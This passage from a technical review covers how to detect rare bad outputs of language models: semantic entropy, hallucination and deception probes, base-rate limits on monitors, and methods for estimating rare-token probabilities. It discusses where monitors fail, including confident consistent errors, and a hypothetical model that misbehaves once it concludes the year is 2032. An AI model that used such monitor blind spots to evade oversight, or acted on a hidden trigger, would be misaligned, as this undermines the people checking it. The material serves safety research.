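A part of a model can control the model's confidence without causing its mistakes. In both studies of verbal confidence, the intervention changed the model's confidence rating after the model had answered, so it could make a wrong answer look less certain but couldn't prevent it. Even perfect control of the overconfidence circuit wouldn't explain why the model answered that Feilden was an architect.

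Confidence can influence what a model does next. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers steered Gemma 3 27B on questions it could decline to answer. It declined 66.5% of the time with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest steering towards high confidence. This suggests that a safety system could use internal confidence to make a model more cautious. However, they built the steering vector from the difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining, so the vector may contain a direct tendency to decline as well as general uncertainty.

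Entropy neurons are more directly connected to rare outputs, because they change the probability of every unlikely token. In the three-token example, halving the logits raised the probability of token C from 0.24% to 3.9%. Suppose a harmful answer requires three such tokens in a row, with the same logits each time. Its probability would rise from about 1 in 76 million to about 1 in 17,000, even though the most likely answer stayed the same. A point attribution for the most likely answer would not reveal this change. A wider distribution could also make a harmful answer less likely, if that answer is the model's first choice. The studies of entropy neurons measured loss, entropy and factual answers, so it isn't known how much these neurons affect the rate of harmful outputs in practice.

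The experiments also cover a narrow range of models and tasks. The largest model has 27 billion parameters, and most of the questions have short answers that are easy to check. None of the experiments cover harmful requests, long conversations or agents that carry out tasks. The calibration tests of the overconfidence circuit and CoCHI average results over at most about 14,000 questions, too few to reveal a failure that occurs once in a million answers. Rare failures matter for these interventions because the edited GPT-2 XL performed almost normally on ordinary text but failed catastrophically on a handful of unusual sequences.

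## Whether uncertainty signals warn of individual bad outputs

A monitor can flag bad outputs without identifying their cause if some signal reliably accompanies them. In correlational studies, researchers record a candidate signal while a model answers many questions, judge each answer separately, and check whether the signal is higher for bad answers than for good ones. Most of this work concerns *hallucinations*, which are fluent but false answers, because they are common and easy to check against a reference.

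### Detection scores and base rates

A detector flags an output when its signal exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more bad outputs but also flags more good ones. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of bad outputs caught against the share of good outputs flagged at every threshold. The area under this curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad output has a higher signal than a randomly chosen good one. A useless signal has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

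The AUROC doesn't depend on how common bad outputs are, but the chance that an alarm is correct does. Suppose that 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful outputs while flagging 1% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for a million outputs.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |

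Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are right. Yet the detector's AUROC would be about 0.995 if the signals of harmful and harmless outputs were normally distributed with the same spread. Half of its alarms would be right if it flagged only 90 harmless outputs in a million, a false-positive rate of 0.009%.

A detector's alarms are much more likely to be correct in hallucination tests, because hallucinations are common there. Across the experiments in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), the median hallucination rate was 27%, with a range from 4% to 78%. At 27%, 97% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A signal that works well for hallucinations could therefore be nearly useless for making final decisions about rare harms, even if it separated harmful from harmless outputs equally well. It could still be a good first filter, because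 a slower and more accurate check would have to examine only 1% of outputs to cover 90% of the harmful ones.

### Entropy over meanings

Ordinary entropy is a poor warning signal for text because it counts different wordings as different outcomes. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, address this by measuring the spread of meanings, in three steps:

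1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A language model checks whether one answer implies another, and two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Calculate the entropy over the groups.

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{C} p(C)\,\log p(C)$$

Here p(C) is the probability that an answer falls in group C. If the model's own probabilities aren't available, the share of sampled answers in group C can replace p(C).

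For example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib may sometimes correctly answer KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly answer KRAS G12D. If six of ten answers mean G12C and four mean G12D, the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits. If all ten mean G12C but each is worded differently, the semantic entropy is 0, whereas counting each wording as a separate answer would give 3.3 bits.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and task, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.69 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states on questions with known answers.

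The grouping step can raise a false alarm by separating compatible answers, as it did when a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. Long answers need extra steps because two good biographies of the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split long answers into claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions.

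The method targets *confabulations*, defined as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the term for nearly the opposite, errors that recur however the question is phrased.

Like ordinary entropy, semantic entropy barely responds to rare outputs. If a model refuses a request 99.99% of the time and otherwise gives a harmful answer, its semantic entropy is 0.0015 bits, and ten samples have a 0.1% chance of including the harmful answer.

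### Predicting semantic entropy from internal states

Sampling also means that semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as a normal answer. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) introduced a statistical estimator that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced a detector that needs no sampling once it is in use.

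Training a probe starts with sampling ten answers to each of many questions, calculating the semantic entropy for each question, and labeling it high or low. These labels don't require knowing which answers are right. The probe then learns to predict the label from the model's internal state during a single answer. The probes predicted high or low entropy with AUROCs of roughly 0.7 to 0.95, and they worked nearly as well on the state just before the model began to answer. A system could therefore decline a question without first generating anything.

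One check suggests that the probes respond to the model's uncertainty and not just to the type of question. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data included no such passages. But on a biomedical dataset, they suspect that a probe could score well by recognizing yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers.

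Probes trained to predict directly whether an answer was right did about as well as the entropy probes on familiar datasets, but their average AUROC was between 0.02 and 0.11 lower on new ones. An accuracy probe may learn which topics a model is bad at in one dataset, which won't help on another. The entropy probes still did worse than sampled semantic entropy.

### Stronger probes and their transfer to new tasks

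More varied training data has since made direct probes much better. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They used a language model with web search to label these details in thousands of long answers. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The linear probe only reads the model's state, while the adapted probe also makes small changes to the model's weights.

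| Dataset | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Medical answers (new) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics (new) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes were not trained on medical or mathematical questions from these datasets, so the results are good evidence of transfer. The mathematics result is the most surprising, because those answers don't contain the kinds of invented details the probes learned to detect. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, though, semantic entropy was slightly better than the linear probe in mathematics.

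Transfer also depends on the training data. Probes trained on long answers did almost as well on short answers as probes trained on short ones, but probes trained on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers. Probes also worked on text from other models, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC, so they must detect something about the text as well as the uncertainty of the model that wrote it.

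These scores produce many false alarms. On long answers, the best probes caught about 70% of the invented details while flagging 10% of the real ones. If a detector had the same rates for a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 outputs, only about 1 in 1,400 of its alarms would be right. The labels were also imperfect. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in passages, their labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

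*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity measures how unlikely the model's words were under its own probabilities, and the accuracy probe is SAPLMA.

| Detector | Question answering | Summaries | Mathematics | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
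| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy probe | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

Semantic entropy did much worse here than in its original tests, and in mathematics it was barely better than chance. This may be because Li and colleagues used five samples instead of ten, or because long worked solutions are hard to group by meaning. Stated confidence was also a weak signal, which fits the earlier evidence of circuits that inflate it.

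The probe for semantic entropy did far better than semantic entropy itself, so it was probably using information about errors that wasn't in the samples. This advantage isn't reliable, because on Llama-3.2-3B both had an AUROC of 0.66 for question answering. Li and colleagues also trained the probes on part of each dataset, so their comparison doesn't test whether the probes work on other datasets. No detector did well on summaries, where the best AUROC for any of the four main models was 0.70.

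### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A probe's score doesn't show why an answer is likely to be wrong. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a more specific signal, which tracks whether a model recognizes the person or thing in a question. The paper used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break a model's internal state into a small number of active features out of many thousands.

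The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on one group but not the other across all four categories. One feature responded to "LeBron James" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to the invented player "Wilson Brown" and to "Turquoise Submarine".

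These features also affect what the model does. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, even about famous people. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, which may be how it blocks recall of facts.

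Ferrando and colleagues searched for other features just before the answer that could predict errors, using only questions the model had attempted. The best feature in the chat version of Gemma 2B separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it activated on statements that something was unknown, for example that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

Evidence from later work is mostly indirect. *HalluSAE* (2026) also used sparse autoencoders and found features that accompany particular errors, such as swapped names or changed numbers. These are different features, so they don't show how well the original ones predict errors on new questions. The probes of Obeso and colleagues had higher AUROCs than the original features, but on different models and questions.

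Name recognition can partly explain why a model is uncertain, because the model may not recognize a name. It could also lead to a confident error if the known-name feature responds to a name the model knows nothing about, since the model may then answer when it should decline.

### Errors made with high certainty

The main objection to using uncertainty as a warning is that a model can be wrong and certain. Farquhar acknowledged in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that semantic entropy won't catch consistent mistakes, and said that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

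Uncertainty signals can miss errors that come from common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. Average entropy was only slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones (0.115 against 0.060), and its AUROC was 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Probes on the model's internal states had AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.92.

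A model can also be certain of a wrong answer even when it can give the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in all of six attempts. They then asked the same questions in a different setting, for example in the voice of a child who needed help with a school project. When the model answered wrongly in the new setting, they measured its certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy. They counted the model as certain if its certainty was above the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers.

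Between 10% and 40% of these errors were above the certainty threshold. Any imperfect signal will leave some errors above its threshold, so this alone doesn't prove that high-certainty errors are a distinct type. Simhi and colleagues compared the high-certainty errors from two settings and found that they tended to recur on the same questions. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, with certainty measured by token probability, the two sets overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

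Confident errors persisted in larger models and after chat training. Gemma-2-27B made its errors with at least as much certainty as the 9-billion-parameter version. In one comparison, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the chat version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

Ordinary prompts also cause these errors, even without a child's voice that might invite bad answers. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, used prompts that told models to be accurate and truthful. Given such a prompt, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear, which is correct, to the Arctic fox. Across all the prompts, the models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 14% of the questions they had previously answered correctly every time. Errors with high certainty made up 9% to 43%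 of cases.

These results also suggest sampling answers to several wordings of a prompt instead of repeating one wording. Rewording might reveal an error that the model makes every time it sees the same prompt, which repetition can't do. A detector that grouped answers across wordings could catch some of the errors that standard semantic entropy misses, using a similar amount of compute.

### What other internal signals catch

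Some internal signals can look abnormal even when the model's output is certain. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Too Consistent to Detect* by comparing detectors on two kinds of error. An error was consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning, and inconsistent otherwise. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two datasets.

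| Signal | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe, new dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe, same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe with a second model, new dataset | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on consistent errors, because the researchers selected errors that don't vary across samples. Its AUROC can even fall below 0.5, since right answers sometimes vary while these wrong ones don't. The probe results are more informative. Probes still detected consistent errors, though less well than other errors, so the model's internal state contains some evidence of an error even when its answers don't vary.

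The last row adds a probe on a second model that reads the first model's answer. This helps because models tend to make different consistent errors. The larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Some of the gain may come from using a more knowledgeable model. On science questions answered by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for the probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself.

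Consistent errors may make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors became much rarer in larger models, while the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Semantic entropy would then miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues trained probes specifically on errors that models made with high certainty despite knowing the answer. These probes outperformed general methods by only 1% to 5%.

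### From wrong answers to harmful ones

A harmful answer can be correct. Instructions for making a weapon, for example, are harmful because they are accurate. A model that lies may also be certain of the truth. There is no obvious reason to expect detectors of factual errors to flag either case.

A more direct approach is to train a probe on the harmful behaviour itself. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied deception probes trained on pairs of contrasting instructions. Existing probes raised false alarms on honest answers and missed some types of deception. A single improved probe increased the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact increased it by 0.108. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, so a developer needs to decide in advance which type of deception to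 look for.

A limited literature search found no study that compares uncertainty signals with direct probes for harm or deception on the same outputs, although one may exist. It is therefore unclear whether uncertainty signals would add anything to a direct probe.

Uncertainty might help flag harmful answers to requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes fulfils. If the model complies 10% of the time, refusals and harmful answers form two groups with a semantic entropy of about 0.47 bits, which is easy to notice with enough samples. Semantic entropy would be near 0 for a model that always complies, and also for one that complies once in 10,000 attempts.

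For that last case, comparing a finished answer with new samples may work better than measuring entropy. SelfCheckGPT, one of the detectors that Li and colleagues tested, checks whether new samples support or contradict the original answer. A harmful answer would clearly stand out if ten new samples were all refusals. The comparison works best when the harmful answer is rare for that request, but it would also flag unusual harmless answers, such as an original story.

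A fair comparison of these signals has to focus on very low false-positive rates, because an AUROC mostly reflects thresholds that would flag far too many outputs. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.01% with a typical relative error of 10% takes about a million harmless outputs, but *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* used 500 samples per experiment.

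## Rare-output estimates checked against billions of samples

A developer can estimate how often a model produces a given output, instead of looking for warning signs in each output. If the model is small enough to run billions of times, researchers can check the estimate by brute-force sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) built such a test in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

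Their models always output the token with the highest logit, so chance enters only through the input. Given a model M, a distribution D of input texts and a target token t, the task is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x) = t]$$

when the answer lies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. This differs from an elicitation probability, where the query is fixed and the answer is random.

Each method may use about as much computation as 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs of the model, which is far too little to estimate rare outputs by plain sampling. A token with a probability of one in a million has about a 94% chance of never appearing, which makes the estimate 0. If it appears once, the estimate is one in 65,536, about 15 times too high.

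### Sampling where the event is common

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q in which the target token is common, then reweights them. If p(x) is the original probability of input x, and 1[M(x) = t] is 1 when the model outputs t and 0 otherwise, then

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x)=t]=\sum_x p(x)\,\mathbf 1[M(x)=t]=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[M(x)=t]=\mathbb E_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[M(x)=t]\right]$$

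The middle step only multiplies and divides by q(x), so the result is exact as long as q can produce every input that leads to t.

Suppose a model outputs t only when the last two tokens of the input are both "#", and "#" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each position. The probability of t is then one in a million. If q raises the probability of "#" to a half at both positions, a quarter of the samples trigger t. Each of these is weighted by (0.001/0.5)², or 0.000004, so the average is still one in a million. With 65,536 samples, the typical error is 0.7%. Plain sampling would need about 22 billion samples to be as accurate.

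If q covers only some of the triggers, the estimate is still correct on average but almost always wrong in a single run. Suppose "@@" also triggers t and is just as common as "##", but q halves the probability of "@". The true probability of t is then two in a million. In about 98% of runs, the samples contain no "@@" and the estimate is half what it should be. In the rest, a single "@@" with a weight of 4 makes the estimate about 30 times too high.

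In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, Hilton (2025) describes the ideal q as one that makes all triggering inputs more common by the same factor. Unlike an attacker, who needs only one way to trigger the output, an estimator has to cover all of them.

### Two searches guided by gradients

Wu and Hilton built two importance-sampling methods. Both use the gradient of the target logit to estimate roughly how much that logit would change if the token at a given position were replaced.

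Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probabilities at each position separately:

$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\, e^{s_i(x_i)/T}$$

Here sᵢ(xᵢ) is the average gradient for token xᵢ at position i, over inputs drawn from q. The scores and q depend on each other, so the method has to find them together. The temperature T sets how far q moves from the original distribution. If one token scores 3 points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 20 at T = 1 and about 400 at T = 0.5.

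ITGIS can't represent combinations. If the target logit is high only when the last two tokens match, no single token deserves a high score. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore scores the whole input by its actual target logit, M_t(x):

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{M_t(x)/T}$$

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it picks a token position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit each input in proportion to q. Its proposals come from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding prompts that jailbreak chat models.

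### The presumption of independence

ARC was mainly interested in methods that don't need to find a triggering input. Wu and Hilton call their version *activation extrapolation*. It fits a distribution to the model's internal activations, then calculates how often that distribution would produce the target token.

The idea behind it is the *presumption of independence*, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) describe in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* as a default for estimating how often two events occur together. Without any information about how the events are related, one multiplies their probabilities, then revises the result if a connection turns up. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N, and all known corrections raise this estimate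 by only about 30%. The same argument gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, but one of those is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, illustrates the risk with the number of valid Sudoku grids, which is about 7 × 10²¹. Treating the constraints on all rows, columns and blocks as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 grids. Starting from grids in which every block is already valid raises the estimate to about 15,000. In such a grid, if two of the three rows that cross the same blocks are valid, the third must be too, and likewise for columns. Counting only two constraints for each group of three gives about 3 × 10¹⁹. Each dependence someone notices brings the estimate closer, but the method doesn't show how many remain.

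Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) applies the presumption to a model's last internal state, just before the final matrix turns it into logits:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record this state each time.
2. *Whiten* the states, which means transforming them so that every coordinate has a variance of 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. Find the shortest vector in this space that would make the model output t, and split each state into a part a along its direction and a remainder b.
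4. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of combinations in which t has the highest logit.

The last step turns 65,536 real states into 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, synthetic ones. For a given b, the values of a that produce the target output form a single interval, so QLD can use a sorted list of the values of a to count the samples in that interval without checking them one by one.

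Suppose t requires a large a and a large b, each of which occurs in 1 of 1,000 inputs. If the two are independent, they occur together in one of a million inputs, so the real samples will probably contain no such case. But the samples contain about 66 large values of a and 66 of b. Pairing every a with every b therefore gives about 4,300 successful combinations out of 4.3 billion, or one in a million.

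However, whitening removes only correlation, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. A single extreme a appears in 65,536 combinations. If 1% of them trigger t, that one sample adds 1.5 in 10 million to the estimate, even if no real input pairs such an a with such a b. The estimate would be about 150 times too high for a token with a true probability of one in a billion.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), a simple baseline, records the gap between the target logit and the highest logit on each input, fits a normal distribution to the gaps, and calculates how often the gap would reach zero. Small errors in the fit can change the estimate greatly. If the average gap is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, the estimate is about 3 in 10 million, but with a standard deviation of 2.2 it is almost ten times higher. According to Hilton, QLD came out of attempts to model the logits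 as normal, which failed because the distribution fit ordinary inputs well but not the tails.

### How the four methods did

Wu and Hilton tested models with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. The eight input distributions included strings of hexadecimal digits, random English words, and random Python tokens that end in a colon. In every distribution, each token is independent of the others. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. For each combination of model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens whose probabilities were in the right range, giving 6,144 probabilities to estimate with each method.

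They scored the estimates with the *Itakura–Saito loss*. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

$$r - \ln r - 1$$

The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate, and it depends only on the ratio between the true probability and the estimate, so a tenfold error counts the same at one in 100,000 as at one in a billion. An estimate of 0 has an infinite loss, and the methods often returned 0. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring, replacing each estimate x with axᶜ + b. They chose a, b and c to minimize the loss, using the true probabilities of other tokens.

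Both search methods, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD on all three models, and QLD beat GLD. GLD was barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen constant, which is equivalent to plain sampling after the adjustment. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens.

The result bears directly on whether explaining distributions is better for anticipating rare outputs. ITGIS's gradient is in effect a point attribution, since it scores each input token by its influence on one logit for one input. ITGIS averages these scores over many inputs, and it beat a method that models the distribution of activations. However, the attributions only guide the search, and the importance weights convert what it finds into a probability. ITGIS also calculates its gradients on inputs from q, where the target token is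 already more likely, so the result doesn't show that explaining ordinary outputs would have been enough.

David Matolcsi, who contributed to the theory behind the work, wrote in the forum exchange *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper* that the paper "reports a negative result about our agenda", though not a conclusive one.

### Whether the comparison was fair

Hilton calls the division into white-box and black-box methods "a little bit arbitrary", because the search methods use gradients that pass through every layer, while QLD uses only the last layer. In this sense, the search methods use more of the model's internal structure than QLD does, so the result is not evidence against methods that look inside the model.

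The scores also don't reflect how much compute each method needs. ITGIS and MHIS start again for each token, so each needs the equivalent of about 17 million runs to cover all 256 tokens in one distribution. QLD reuses the same 65,536 runs for all of them. A developer with thousands of outputs to check might prefer QLD for that reason alone. But QLD stops getting more accurate as the number of samples grows, because its main source of error is the independence assumption.

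Some features of the test favour search. The target is a single logit, so search can always follow a gradient towards it. The test also uses independent input tokens, which ITGIS requires, whereas QLD and GLD work with any distribution that can be sampled. On the other hand, ITGIS and MHIS are fairly simple search methods, and ARC acknowledges that more advanced samplers might have done better still.

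The methods also give a developer different things. A successful search produces actual inputs that trigger the output, while QLD produces only a number.

### A case where search must fail

SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, designed so that the only way to find an input for a chosen output is to guess. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* considers a model that computes this function. A search for an input that gives 256 zeros would never succeed, because the gradient doesn't help and a random guess works about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts. Every importance-sampling method would therefore return 0.

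Christiano and colleagues get a quick estimate from the presumption of independence, treating the inputs to each operation inside SHA-256 as independent. Essentially every intermediate value is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, as is each of the 256 output bits, so the estimated probability of all zeros is 2⁻²⁵⁶. This doesn't settle whether any input produces all zeros, but the same reasoning gives a 63% chance that at least one 256-bit input does.

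QLD would fail on this example too. It splits the state into only two parts, so the smallest nonzero probability it can estimate is one in 4.3 billion. The example supports the general strategy of reasoning about distributions, which other methods, such as cumulant propagation, apply to every layer.

Hilton gives a more realistic version, in which a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write convincing documents from 2032, but they can randomize the details they are unsure of, such as the name of the president. Suppose three neurons each respond to a different clue, and the model misbehaves when all three are active. An analyst who finds this structure could estimate the probability of misbehavior from how often each neuron is active, without seeing them active together.

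The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* extends the idea to a catastrophe that requires 20 features to be active at once, where each is active in 1 of 100 inputs. The probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁴⁰ if the features are independent, but 1 in 100 if one hidden cause activates all 20. The individual rates are the same in both cases, so an accurate estimate also requires knowing how the features are connected.

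### Scoring without the answers

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models, distributions and true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu objected to adjusting the estimates before scoring, because the adjustment requires the true probabilities, which a developer doesn't have. The adjustment especially helps a search that finds nothing, since it replaces each 0 with a reasonable guess. They also fixed a numerical error in the published QLD code, which improved QLD's results.

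Their scoring rule, the *Shifted-Power Bregman loss*, needs no adjustment. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

$$B(q \mid p) = \int_q^p \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is 0. Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by q^(α−2) so that the same relative error counts about equally for all tokens. The exponent α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5 the penalties are equal, and at α = 2 with ε = 0 the rule is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. The table shows the penalties with ε = 0.

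| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |

Without the adjustment, the ranking of the original methods reverses. The next table shows each method's average loss over the eight distributions (lower is better) and includes a new method, GA-AMLS.

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
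|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

At α = 1.5, a search method beat QLD in only 2 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. The searches often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned 0. The penalty for these zeros falls steeply as ε grows, so the exact size of QLD's lead means little. Still, a developer who gets an estimate of 0 learns almost nothing about whether the true probability is one in a million or one in a billion. The earlier result, in which averaged point attributions beat a model of the distribution, therefore depended on information that would be missing in practice.

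### Splitting the event into likelier steps

GA-AMLS stands for Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting. Multilevel splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of likelier ones. For a score s and rising levels L₁ to L_K,

$$\Pr(s \ge L_K) = \Pr(s \ge L_1)\,\prod_{k=2}^{K} \Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

The score here is the target logit minus the highest other logit, and the last level is 0, above which the target token has the highest logit. The method starts with 2,000 internal states. It sets the first level so that about 40% of them score above it, keeps only those, and copies them until there are 2,000 again. It then moves every state by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would take the score below the level, and sets the next level in the same way. Fifteen rounds at 40% reach a probability of about one in a million, and 23 reach about one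 in a billion.

The true distribution of internal states is unknown, so the random steps have to follow an assumed one. Parulekar and Liu use a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails, in each whitened coordinate. A value of 6 or more has a probability of about one in a billion under a standard normal distribution, but about one in 1,100 under their default Student-t. They tested several tail weights on 12 target tokens for hexadecimal inputs, the hardest case. With a normal distribution, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. With their default only one was, and with still heavier tails none were. Heavier tails had little effect on the estimates for two other input distributions, and 12 tokens are a small sample.

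Heavy tails also explain why QLD overestimates. Real activations contain outliers that survive whitening, and QLD combines them with states from unrelated inputs. Its estimates are too high mainly for the rarest tokens, where a few false combinations have the largest effect. GA-AMLS has less overall bias, but its default distribution also treats the whitened coordinates as independent. When Parulekar and Liu gave the coordinates a shared tail, so that they tend to be extreme together, the one remaining failure in the hexadecimal test disappeared.

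### The cost of guessing too low

The better method depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. GA-AMLS beat QLD in 20 of the 24 combinations when underestimates and overestimates were penalized equally, and in none when underestimates were penalized more. GA-AMLS makes a few severe underestimates, and at α = 2, one estimate that is 1,000 times too low outweighs about 170 that are 1,000 times too high. A method that tends to overestimate is safer for a developer who wants to rule out a catastrophe, but it would create extra work for a team that has to investigate every alarm.

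QLD wins at α = 2 partly because its estimates are biased upward, and such a bias is easy to add to any method. But its errors also vary less from token to token than GA-AMLS's. Their standard deviation corresponds to a factor of between 4 and 63, depending on the model and distribution, compared with 5 to about 1,300 for GA-AMLS. QLD's bias grows as tokens become rarer, so a correction based on more common tokens would be too small for the rare tokens that matter most.

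The true probabilities are estimated from samples, so they are uncertain too. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 2³² runs, which gives a typical error of 48%. This is small compared with the errors of the methods, but it makes close comparisons between them less reliable. After Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5. GA-AMLS has its greatest advantage on the rarest tokens, while QLD did better on the two larger models for tokens that appeared at least 2,000 times (a probability above about one in 2 million).

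GA-AMLS is also slow. It takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as QLD, and 3 to 7 times as long as the search methods.

### From single tokens to harmful text

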